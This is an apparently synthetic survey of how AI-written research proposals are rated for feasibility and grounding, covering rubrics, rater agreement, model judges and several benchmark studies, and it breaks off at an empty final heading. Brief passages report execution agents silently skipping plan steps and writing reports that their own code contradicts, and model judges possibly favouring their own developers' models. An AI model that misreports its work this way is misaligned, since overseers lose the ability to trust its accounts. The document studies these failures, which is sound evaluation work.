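# Evaluating AI-generated research proposals: expert ratings of feasibility and grounding, and what happens when the proposals are run

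## What is being judged, and what counts as success

A research proposal is a written plan that states a question or hypothesis and the method and experiments that would test it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write proposals in many fields of science, and researchers have begun to study how good they are. In some studies, experienced scientists rate the written proposals. In others, people or software agents (language models that write and run code with little supervision) carry them out. The central question is whether highly rated proposals produce good results when they are carried out.

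How proposals are judged matters because writing one now takes far fewer resources than testing it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 per topic, still more than most laboratories would try. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that the automated research system DeepScientist generated roughly 5,000 ideas, of which only 21 led to real innovations, and adds that many academic laboratories cannot afford to check ideas on that scale.

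Some proposals are cheap and quick to test. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, cite one system that produced whole papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. But the $15 system ran small machine-learning experiments from prepared templates. Even small experiments add up when they have to be repeated. Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *HARPA*, ran each of 1,222 proposals five times because their agent's code varied from one attempt to the next. When a person carries out the experiments, one proposal can take weeks or months.

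### Six qualities of a proposal

A proposal is feasible if a stated executor, the person or agent who carries it out, can do so within stated limits of time, money, data and equipment. The term has no fixed meaning unless the executor is specified. The experts in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) assumed a typical PhD-level researcher with one to two months. Vasu and colleagues trained a scoring model for a particular agent, CodeScientist. The model ranks proposals lower if they need human participants or private data, which CodeScientist cannot get, even though a psychologist might find the same proposals easy to carry out.

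Grounding is how well the existing literature supports a proposal's claims and motivation, and whether the proposal places them correctly within that literature. Grounding is easy to confuse with feasibility. For example, AI Idea Bench, a set of idea-writing tasks, estimates the feasibility of each step in a plan from the citation counts of related papers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, object that a heavily cited method may not suit the step or may not work with the other steps.

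Testability is whether the proposed experiments could produce evidence for or against the hypothesis. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) requires each proposal to list its predictions and the observation that would refute each one. Soundness also requires that the design can support the conclusion the proposal's author wants to draw. Studies define these terms differently, so the definition in a study's scoring form matters more than the label. For example, *AutoResearch* (2026) includes an empirically testable hypothesis in its definition of grounding.

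Novelty is how far an idea departs from existing work. Expected effectiveness is a rater's forecast, before any experiment, of how well the proposed method will work. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, argue that a scientific idea needs both novelty and value, since novelty alone gives arbitrary ideas and value alone gives redundant ones. Their "value" covers correctness, plausibility, feasibility and usefulness, which are too many qualities for one score to capture. An overall score has the same problem. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) Sorting those proposals by overall score would therefore have shown almost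 nothing about which ones reviewers thought feasible.

An invented example shows how a proposal can have one of these qualities and lack another. A student suggests that a language model will answer medical exam questions more accurately if it first writes an objection to its own draft answer. The student plans to ask a commercial model 1,000 public exam questions, once in the ordinary way and once with the objection step, and compare the share of correct answers.

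The proposal is feasible, because the student can do this in a week for a modest fee, and testable, because accuracy might rise, fall or stay the same. It is not sound, because the objection makes the model write more before it answers, and the extra computation alone could raise accuracy. The student needs a third condition in which the model writes just as much but the text contains no objection. If the introduction also claims that nobody has ever had a model criticise its own answers, the proposal fails on grounding and loses most of its novelty, because researchers have published on this for years. Its expected effectiveness might still be respectable, because similar methods have worked before.

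If the student had to retrain a 176-billion-parameter model instead of using the commercial model, the question and the literature would stay the same, but the project would be beyond the student, though not beyond a large company. One of Si and colleagues' reviewers raised this objection to a real AI-written proposal that called for retraining a model of that size.

### The ladder of outcomes

After someone runs a proposal, "it worked" can mean at least six things. They form a rough ladder, illustrated here with the medical-exam proposal.

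| Outcome | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The code finishes | The program reaches its end and returns results | Two accuracy figures appear |
| The run is faithful | The executor did what the plan describes | The model really did write an objection before each second answer |
| The evidence is informative | The result counts for or against the hypothesis | The test includes the missing third condition and enough questions to detect a difference |
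| The evidence supports the hypothesis | The result goes the way the author predicted | Objections raise accuracy, and writing of equal length does not |
| The method beats a baseline | It outperforms an existing method under the same conditions | Objections help more than the best known form of self-criticism |
| Reviewers value the finished work | Experts who see the results think them worth having | A panel scores the paper well |

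If a careful run shows that objections make no difference, it has produced informative evidence but has not supported the hypothesis. Studies differ on whether such a run counts as a success. For Vasu and colleagues, success means a faithful run, whatever the result. They count a run as a failure if it contains implementation errors, or if both its faithfulness and its verdict on the hypothesis are inconclusive, and they label the rest uncertain. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes 36 runs of an automated research system: 16 supported the hypothesis, 17 gave mixed results and 2 refuted it. The system's success rate is therefore 44% if success means support and 97% if any of these three verdicts counts. Its designers treat refuted and mixed verdicts as intended behaviour, which is reasonable because a system that never refuted a hypothesis would be suspect.

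A run that finishes is only weak evidence that the agent solved the task or followed the proposal. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark of 102 scientific programming tasks on which a Claude model's programs ran in 92.2% of cases but solved the task in only 32.4%, taking the best of three attempts. Newer models have long overtaken this one, but the gap between running and solving is still relevant. Runs that depart from the proposal are harder to catch because their results look normal. Si and colleagues built an agent to carry out ideas and found that it often skipped or altered steps in the baseline or the proposed method, even though its code ran without errors. Zhang and colleagues also describe a check on AstaBench, a suite of research tasks. In 16% of judgments, a requirement looked satisfied in the agent's written report, but the agent's own code or files contradicted it. An evaluation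 based on the reports alone will count some of these cases as successes.

Beating a strong baseline is even rarer. In ResearchGym, agents start from a working repository with the original paper's method removed. The main agent improved on the strongest available baseline in one of 15 runs, with a limit of 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

The rungs of the ladder above the third need not be reached in order. A method can beat its baseline even if the hypothesis about why it works is wrong, for example if the medical-exam gain came only from longer answers. Reviewers may also value a clean refutation, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that their scores for an idea can change after execution.

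### Scores, pairs and blinding

Most studies collect ratings with a rubric, a form that names the qualities to be rated and describes what each score means, so that one rater's 6 resembles another's. On Liu and colleagues' ten-point form, 5 or 6 means "partly adequate with consequential gaps". *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) uses a five-point form on which a feasible project has a realistic timeline and a clear treatment of risks and contingencies. These descriptions do not make raters use the whole scale. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), language models' ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale, so nearly every idea looked acceptable, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly.

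The alternative is pairwise choice, in which the rater sees two proposals and picks the better one. Raters don't have to agree on what a score of 6 means, and chance accuracy of 50% provides a baseline. Si and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting the review scores of conference papers directly, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper from a pair 71.4% of the time. The gain is smaller for ideas that nobody has tried. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports pairwise accuracy between 53% and 61%, and the models' preferences shifted when the researchers reworded a question without changing its logic.

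The score expected by chance depends on the format. It is 20% for picking the best of five and zero for a correlation. A percentage of agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts compared AI-written answers to scientific questions and could declare a tie. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs. If a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counts as half an agreement, the same data give 82.9%.

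Blinding keeps raters from knowing who or what wrote a proposal. Writing style can reveal the author even when names are removed, so Si and colleagues had a model rewrite every proposal in one style. A member of the team checked that each human proposal kept its content. In a small test after the rewriting, experts correctly identified whether an idea came from an AI or a human 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

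### Agreement between raters, and model judges

Inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters reach the same judgment compared with chance, is low for proposals. Si and colleagues split their reviewers at random, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two machine-learning conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time, evidently because they could see results.

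*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyses 98 of those proposals by repeatedly splitting each one's ratings into two groups. The correlation between the groups was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. In the standard statistical model of measurement error, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.123, a single expert's feasibility rating on these proposals could correlate with an execution outcome at about 0.35 at most. Averaging the ratings of ten such experts would raise that ceiling to about 0.76, if their errors are independent. These estimates are rough because most of the proposals had only two ratings.

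Expert time is expensive, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares proposals. The usual defence is that the judge agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas and correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra correlated with them at 0.59 and fell behind only on soundness. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between two experts, and 0.51 to 0.59 between their three best judges and the experts' average. Their comparison slightly favours the judges, because the average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge matched individual experts on 68% of choices between finished reports, while two experts matched each other on 58%. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error on the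 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge's lead may be due to chance.

Pooled figures can also hide items on which human raters disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines three benchmarks for model judges and finds that, for every criterion, human raters lacked strong consensus on more than a third of the items. Agreement among models is not, by itself, good evidence that they judge as experts do. Two model judges in *LitReview Arena* (2026) agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched experts poorly, perhaps because both favour polished prose.

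### Predicting for systems and for single proposals

A rating can predict which system writes better proposals without predicting which individual proposals will work. For example, suppose two hypothetical systems write four proposals each, and a proposal succeeds if it runs.

| | Rated 8 | Rated 6 | Rated 4 | Mean rating | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | one runs, one fails | one runs, one fails | – | 7 | 2 of 4 |
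| System B | – | both fail | both fail | 5 | 0 of 4 |

The better-rated system succeeds more often, so the ratings put the two systems in the right order. Within System A, the ratings don't help predict which proposals will succeed, since a proposal rated 8 has the same 50% chance as one rated 6. A laboratory that has already chosen System A and can run two of its proposals would do just as well to choose them at random.

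Pooling all eight proposals hides the fact that ratings did not predict success within System A. Across the pool, the correlation between rating and success is 0.41, and if we pair every success with every failure, the success has the higher rating in 75% of pairs, counting ties as half. Within System A, the same two figures are 0 and 50%. All the apparent predictive skill comes from the difference between the systems. To show that ratings predict which individual proposals succeed, a study has to compare proposals from the same source or otherwise remove the differences between sources.

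Real data show a similar drop, though so far mostly in agreement with experts and on texts other than proposals. When Hwang and colleagues compared a model judge's scores with expert rankings, the rank correlation was 0.40 for scores averaged by system and 0.25 for single answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well agents plan experiments, a model judge correlated with two experts at 0.862 and 0.920 when scores were averaged for each model under test, and at 0.590 and 0.723 for single attempts. The two experts' agreement with each other also fell, from 0.940 to 0.651, so much of the drop comes from no longer averaging the scores and would affect any rater. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) finds that model judges can reproduce people's average scores for proposals without consistently telling the stronger proposals from the weaker, with larger gaps for novelty and feasibility.

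System-level figures are based on very few data points. Hwang and colleagues had six systems, and leaving out one raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.70.

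## A blind comparison of human and AI ideas by NLP researchers

In 2024, Si and colleagues at Stanford University ran the first large experiment in which experts scored research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. Of the 104 natural language processing (NLP) researchers who took part, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both. The reviewers found the AI ideas more novel than the human ones and about as feasible. The language model it tested is now old, but researchers still use the study's ratings as test data and its review form as a template.

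### Three sets of ideas

The study compared three sets of 49 ideas, one written by human participants and two by an AI agent. The agent chose the ideas for one of its sets from a pool it had generated. The study's first author chose the other set by hand from the same pool, to estimate how good the agent's ideas would look if they were selected better. About a third of the hand-picked ideas were also in the agent's own selection.

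All the ideas concerned prompting, or better ways to instruct a model, usually without retraining it. The team set seven topics: social bias, code generation, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each human writer chose one, and the agent supplied an idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by picking more fashionable subjects. Both the writers and the agent filled in the same template, which asked for a title, problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, worked test cases and a fallback plan.

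A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide whether it came from a human or an AI. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, and reviewers may have taken the extra detail as a sign of quality.

The team recruited participants through NLP chat channels, social media and a conference. Participants had to be in the United States and to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Each writer had ten days to produce one idea and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas. Writers spent 5.5 hours on average. Reviewers earned $25 per review and spent about 32 minutes on each. Most participants were PhD students (36 of the 49 writers and 63 of the 79 reviewers), but 72 of the reviewers had already reviewed for major conferences or journals. Each idea received two to four reviews.

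On the review form, reviewers score each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality, and give a written reason for each score. They judge feasibility for "a typical CS PhD student" with one to two months, ample access to commercial models and few GPUs. A 6 means that the student could do the project "with some reasonable planning", and a 10 means a few days of easy work. A 1 means that the idea "doesn't make sense" or that its experiments "are flawed and cannot be implemented", so a low feasibility score can reflect a bad design as well as a project that needs more resources than the student has. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* later adapted the form and kept nearly the same description of who would carry out the project.

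### How the agent produced its ideas

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024. It first collected up to 120 papers on the topic from the database Semantic Scholar. It could search by keyword, look for papers similar to a given one, or follow reference lists. The model then scored the papers for relevance, empirical content and interest.

Next, the agent wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic. Half the time, its prompt included ten papers drawn at random from the 20 best. The prompt also listed the titles of earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

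The model still repeated many of its ideas. To remove duplicates, the agent used a second model to convert each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8 (identical vectors score 1). Only about 5% of the ideas remained. The share of new ideas kept falling as the agent wrote more, so a longer run would have added little. Even the remaining ideas could be very similar. Two seed ideas on uncertainty, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", counted as different because their similarity was 0.77.

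The agent expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals, then rejected any that matched a published paper, needed more labour or hardware than a typical academic laboratory has, or contained contradictions. This filter removed only about 1% of the proposals.

To rank the rest, the agent relied on the model's ability to pick the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions. It ran a five-round Swiss-system tournament, in which the model compared proposals with similar running scores and the winner of each pair earned a point. The highest scorers entered the study. The team had tested this ranker on about 1,200 conference submissions. The ten papers it ranked highest had an average review score of 6.42, and the ten it ranked lowest averaged 4.69. But researchers had already carried out the ideas in those papers and thought the results worth submitting, so the test is weaker evidence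 of how well the ranker sorts untried ideas.

### Scores and written reasons

The table gives the mean scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the human ideas when every review counts as a separate data point.

| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the agent | AI ideas, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64* | 5.81* |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19* | 5.46* |
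| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34* |

The AI ideas were still rated significantly more novel when Si and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. They first averaged the scores for each idea, since reviews of the same idea are not independent, and then compared scores within each reviewer, since some reviewers are more generous than others. With one averaged score per idea, the ideas the agent selected itself were no longer rated significantly more exciting than the human ideas.

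Neither the human nor the AI ideas scored especially well in absolute terms. The average AI idea scored between 5 and 6 for novelty. On the form, 5 means that an idea differs too little from existing work for a new paper, and 6 means that it probably differs enough. The human ideas and the AI ideas that the agent selected itself both averaged just under 5 overall, which the form describes as marginally below the acceptance threshold of a major conference.

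The AI ideas scored 0.27 points lower on feasibility, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also fitted a statistical model to account for differences between topics, reviewers and ideas. Its estimate was 0.30 points lower for the AI ideas (standard error 0.294), which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.88 points lower to 0.28 higher. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, but also with a feasibility deficit as large as the AI ideas' lead in novelty.

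One reason for this uncertainty is that reviewers differed so much. In the same model, feasibility scores had a variance of 1.035 between reviewers and 0.476 between ideas, so a score depended more on the reviewer than on the idea. Reviewers also agreed on which ideas were good and which were bad only 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of finished conference papers.

In their written comments, reviewers criticized some AI ideas for requiring a very large model to be retrained, a dataset that did not exist, or native speakers to check the output by hand. One reviewer could not tell how to compute a weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation", and another pointed out that a dataset meant for question answering contained only statements. Reviewers also objected to unrealistic assumptions, such as that a model can reliably flag its own hallucinations. They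 found the human ideas better grounded in existing research and practical constraints, though often incremental. The team used Claude 3.5 to group these comments and checked the groups by hand, but gives no counts, so we can't tell which problems lowered the scores most.

### Model judges on the same ideas

Si and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the ideas in the top quarter of expert scores from those in the bottom quarter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best of five model judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, was right 53.3% of the time, and the worst, the automated reviewer from The AI Scientist system, was right 43.3% of the time. The team concluded that language models could not yet evaluate ideas reliably.

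The sample is too small to show that the models were worse than people. The top and bottom quarters of the study's roughly 130 distinct ideas held about 65 ideas in total, so the difference between 53.3% for the best model and 56.1% for people comes to about two ideas.

Newer models do better. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score 98 of the same proposals. The panel's average feasibility scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.33 to 0.38, depending on which model had reformatted the proposals, while the two halves of the experts correlated with each other at 0.123. This comparison favours the panel, because its scores were compared with the average of all of an idea's reviewers rather than half of them. The models may also have seen the ratings in training, since the Stanford team released them in 2024. Even so, the 2024 finding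 about model judges looks out of date.

### Limits of the design

The human writers probably did not offer their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea after joining the study. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, which is close to their median. The agent entered only the best 4 to 11 of roughly 200 ideas per topic. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the study as a comparison of two ways of generating and selecting ideas. This may not matter to a laboratory deciding whether to use such an agent, since the agent is meant to produce many ideas and keep a few. But the result does not show that the model's ideas were better than these researchers' best. A fairer test would have each researcher write a long list of ideas and let a panel choose from it.

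Restricting the study to prompting research also makes feasibility look like less of a problem than it is in most of science. The team chose prompting because it needs little hardware and they wanted people to carry out the ideas later. Such projects rarely need laboratory equipment or patients, and the team instructed reviewers on the form to assume ample access to commercial models. These easy conditions partly explain why human and AI ideas both averaged above 6 for feasibility. In a field where experiments are expensive, ideas from an AI that misjudges resources could fall much further behind human ideas on feasibility.

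A third weakness is that the reviewers judged feasibility from the text alone, spending about half an hour on each proposal. Nobody wrote code or checked whether the data was usable. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) later had researchers carry out both human and AI ideas.

The team disclosed that the first author, who picked the third set by hand, had predicted before the study that the AI would win, while the other two authors expected no difference. This matters little for the main result, because the AI ideas also won on novelty when the agent chose them.

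### Later comparisons

The 2024 scores describe one agent running on one model, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* shows how much the agent's design matters. It ran the Stanford agent and the idea-writing stage of The AI Scientist on the same newer model, GPT-5.4, with 40 topics from across the sciences. On a ten-point scale, model judges gave the Stanford agent's ideas 4.37 for feasibility and 7.16 for originality, and The AI Scientist's ideas 7.90 for feasibility and 4.69 for originality. Feasibility differed by 3.5 points even though both agents used the same model, so a finding about the feasibility of AI ideas applies only to the system that produced them.

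#### Ideation Arena

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI systems in August 2026. The 105 reviewers were computer science researchers, including PhD students, postdocs, faculty and people in industry, and 89 listed NLP among their fields. Each system received the titles and abstracts of the works that a published paper cites, and had to propose a new method without searching further. Reviewers saw two proposals at a time, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on each of five criteria. The team converted more than 6,000 votes into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to turn wins and losses into a single number per player.

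GPT-5.1 ranked first for overall quality with a rating of 1,294. GPT-4o, which the Stanford team had tested as a judge in 2024, ranked 21st with 830. Their feasibility ratings were 1,181 and 925. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means GPT-5.1 would win about 81% of feasibility comparisons between them, counting ties as half a win. Reviewers therefore seem to find newer models' proposals more feasible. However, the study included no human ideas, so it cannot show whether AI systems have caught up with researchers on feasibility. Its feasibility question also mentioned hardware and data but didn't specify who would carry out the proposal or by when.

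Ratings on the five criteria were strongly correlated with one another (above 0.95), whereas in the Stanford study feasibility was almost uncorrelated with the overall score. The two results are compatible because the Stanford figure describes individual reviews, while Chen and colleagues compared system averages. A system that writes more detailed proposals may score higher on every criterion. Length also had some influence, as reviewers comparing systems of similar strength judged the longer proposal more feasible 56.5% of the time.

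Individual votes were as noisy as in 2024. When at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on feasibility 53.8% of the time, the lowest rate for any criterion. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 for feasibility, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. That value is hard to reconcile with so low a percentage. The ranking of systems still barely changed when the team left out half of the reviewers, because each system had taken part in more than 400 comparisons.

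Feasibility was also the hardest criterion for model judges. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the experts' choice 64.6% of the time on feasibility and 72.6% on overall quality. Chen and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably stand in for experts. But if they calculated agreement between model and expert the same way as agreement between two experts, this model matched an expert more often than a second expert did.

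#### IdeaTaste

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with real papers in November 2026. Eleven people with reviewing experience scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from that year, without being told which was which. The documents came from four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Each document received two reviews.

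On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored below the papers by 4 points on presentation, 12 on feasibility (63.8 against 75.4) and 20 on expected success (50.4 against 70.7). Reviewers rated expected success by choosing one of five probability bands. The average AI proposal fell in the 30% to 50% band, and the average paper came close to the 50% to 70% band. This gap was widest, at 26 points, between AI proposals that resembled no paper from 2026 and papers that no proposal resembled. It was 15 points between the proposals and papers that did resemble each other.

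This looks like a reversal of the 2024 result, in which AI ideas scored slightly higher than human ones on expected effectiveness, but the human work was much stronger this time. It consisted of finished projects rather than ideas that researchers had thought up within ten days, and authors tend to drop projects that fail. The AI proposals came mostly from small or cheap models, and no tournament picked out the best ones. Model quality does not explain the whole gap, because the AI proposals would still trail by about 17 points on expected success without the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout.

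Reviewers may also have seen the papers' results, which would lead them to expect the methods to succeed. They read each document's title, abstract and a structured summary. The summary left out results, but abstracts of papers usually report them, and Zhong and colleagues do not mention removing them. The blinding was also weak. Reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews and the papers in 39%, so a low opinion of AI-written research could have lowered the proposals' scores.

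## Rubrics that state the budget: AlphaIdeaBench and TIGER

Experts can disagree about feasibility because they picture different budgets. Si and colleagues gave their reviewers a budget in words, including "limited GPU compute", which could mean one GPU or eight. That vagueness may be one reason *Ground, Iterate, Trace* found so little agreement among those reviewers on feasibility.

In late 2026, two teams published rubrics that define feasibility more precisely. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the budget in numbers and scores it separately from the quality of the planned evidence. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives no budget and scores practicality and scientific validity together.

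### Tasks and budgets in AlphaIdeaBench

AlphaIdeaBench has 100 machine-learning tasks. In half of them, a system receives the official call for papers of a conference workshop, which leaves the question fairly open. In the other half, it receives the open problems from a published survey and has to address at least one. For example, the task on models that use software tools lists four problems, including how to choose among thousands of tools and how to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a tool's output hijack the model.

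Every proposal has the same ten fields, including baselines, success criteria and a resource plan. The system that writes the proposal and the model that judges it both receive the budget. The main study uses the academic budget below, and a smaller experiment uses all three.

| Budget | A100 processors | GPU hours | Credit for commercial models | Time | Labelling by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
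| Student | 1 | 20 | $20 | 2 weeks | 8 hours |
| Academic | 4 | 200 | $200 | 8 weeks | 40 hours |
| Lab | 8 | 2,000 | $2,000 | 16 weeks | 80 hours |

The limit on GPU hours matters more than the number of GPUs. Four GPUs running continuously for eight weeks would use 5,376 GPU hours, but the academic budget allows only 200.

### Separate scores for evidence and budget

The judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scores each proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, one at a time, and answers a checklist for each quality. Four concern validity, including grounding and testability, and four concern novelty. The other four concern feasibility: whether the method can work technically, whether the data is available, whether the project fits the budget, and whether the planned test would be credible, which Zhou and colleagues call verification feasibility. The scales for budget and verification feasibility are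 roughly as follows.

| Score | Verification | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No credible test is possible, for example because there is no data or baseline | The plan is clearly over budget and allows no meaningful test |
| 2 | The evidence would be indirect, too thin or very unreliable | Key resources fall so far short that the project stays a concept |
| 3 | A first test is possible, but with limited scale, controls or measurements | A small proof of concept fits, but the full test does not |
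| 4 | The procedure, baselines and metrics are clear, with basic controls | Reasonable experiments fit |
| 5 | The plan is rigorous and reproducible, and could rule out rival explanations | The project needs clearly less than the budget, with room to repeat runs |

A shortage of resources lowers only the budget score. In the generative biology task, one system proposed designing proteins from the many shapes a molecule takes instead of one fixed shape. The judge gave the proposal 5 for verification but 2 for budget, because the calculations would not fit into 200 GPU hours. From the separate scores, a reader can see that the experiment is well designed but needs too much compute.

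The rule does not cover other faults. The top testability score also requires controls and an analysis of alternative explanations, so a proposal can lose points twice for a missing control. An incomplete text loses even more points. In the task on symmetry and geometry, one draft broke off at the heading of its method section. The judge gave it 2 for testability and for technical, data and budget feasibility, and 1 for verification.

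The overall score is a plain average of all twelve scores, so it also partly hides the difference between proposals that fit the budget and those that don't. The protein proposal didn't fit the budget but averaged 4.17, higher than two proposals for the same task that did. A proposal with 1 for budget and 5 for everything else would average 4.67, higher than the 4.31 average of the best system in the study. It would make more sense to set a minimum budget score and compare only the proposals that meet it.

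The feasibility scores hardly differ among strong systems, but they were much lower for a weak model. Eight systems running on Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 4.27 and 4.88 for budget and between 4.64 and 5.00 for verification, so their ranking depends mostly on novelty. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the model in the best system, CoI-Agent, with Llama 4 Scout, the averages fell to 2.80 for budget and 1.70 for verification.

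The high scores might also reflect a lenient judge, since Gemini 3.7 Flash was scoring its own proposals. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, ranked the eight systems in a similar order (rank correlation 0.81). But when the two judges compared different models running inside CoI-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked itself first and GPT-5 mini ranked GPT-5.4 mini first. Each judge may be favouring proposals from its own developer's models.

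### Checking the judge against peer reviews

To test the judge, Zhou and colleagues collected reviewers' comments on 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. The reviewers had not scored the four kinds of novelty in the rubric, so Gemini 3.7 Flash converted their comments into scores from 1 to 5. In a separate pass, the same model scored each paper from its title and abstract alone.

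The two scores for the novelty of the problem and of the method were within one point on 94% to 97% of papers, depending on the conference, but identical on only 43% to 58%. For the novelty of the setting, they were within one point on 81% to 88%, but reviewers had discussed it for only 31 to 56 papers per conference.

Agreement within one point is easy to reach here because both sets of scores for problem and method averaged close to 3. A judge that gave every paper a 3 would miss only the papers scored 1 or 5 from reviewers' comments. Using the same model for both sets of scores could also inflate the agreement. More importantly for feasibility, the check covers only novelty. Nobody compared the judge's scores for testability, budget or verification with human scores, so there is no evidence yet that two people using these scales would agree.

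### Changing only the budget

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a larger budget leads to a different proposal. They ran CoI-Agent on three surveys under each of the three budgets, which gave nine proposals. By their own estimates, all nine stayed within their GPU-hour limits.

The robot control experiments grew from a simulated tabletop in the student proposal, to a study of contact forces in the academic proposal, to simulation plus 240 trials on a real robot in the lab proposal. On interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, the student proposal used existing analysis tools without training anything. The academic proposal used a 2-billion-parameter model, and the lab proposal studied step-by-step reasoning in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

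All three proposals on tool use, where experiments need little computing power, dealt with prompt injection and relied on public benchmarks. The larger budgets only added tests, and the lab proposal called for just 740 of its 2,000 GPU hours. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger budget changes the kind of experiment only when a lack of computing power was limiting it.

That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because most combinations of topic and budget had only one run. When the team repeated the tool-use task with the same academic budget, the idea changed from a way to run many tool calls at once to a defence against prompt injection. Some of the differences on the other topics could therefore be due to chance, although chance is less likely to explain experiments that grow steadily with the budget.

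A stated budget can also omit something a proposal needs. The robot proposal needs a robot for 240 trials, but the lab budget lists only processors, credit, weeks and labelling hours. Two raters could agree on the GPU hours and still disagree about whether the team has a robot.

### TIGER's merged scale

Gu and colleagues instead wrote their rubric to train a small language model to suggest ideas that suit a particular researcher. The system first learns the researcher's taste from ratings of earlier ideas, then uses the predicted taste score as a reward during training. To avoid rewarding attractive but poor ideas, a second model scores each idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each point lost on any of these qualities lowers the reward by a quarter of a point.

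The feasibility scale explicitly includes scientific validity. An idea scores 0 if it cannot be done or its main claim cannot be evaluated, and 1 if a major practical or design flaw undermines that claim. A score of 2 means the idea is plausible but leaves real doubt about whether the study would work or what it would prove. A 3 requires a credible, workable test, and a 4 requires an especially convincing one. If the idea makes a causal claim, the judge must also consider whether the main comparison can distinguish that claim from a plausible alternative.

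The instructions tell the judge not to mark an idea down just because it is ambitious, expensive or missing implementation detail. Their rule against double penalties is also broader than AlphaIdeaBench's. One flaw may lower several scores only if it has a separate, justified consequence for each.

The judge clearly affects what the trained model writes. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of three language models that stood in for researchers, preferred ideas from the full system in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version trained without the judge. But that version was trained without any of the five quality scores, so the result is weak evidence about the feasibility scale in particular. Two PhD researchers also rated the ideas, but only for how much they liked each one. As with AlphaIdeaBench, there are no human feasibility scores to compare with the judge's, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's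 reliability needs further testing.

### One proposal on both scales

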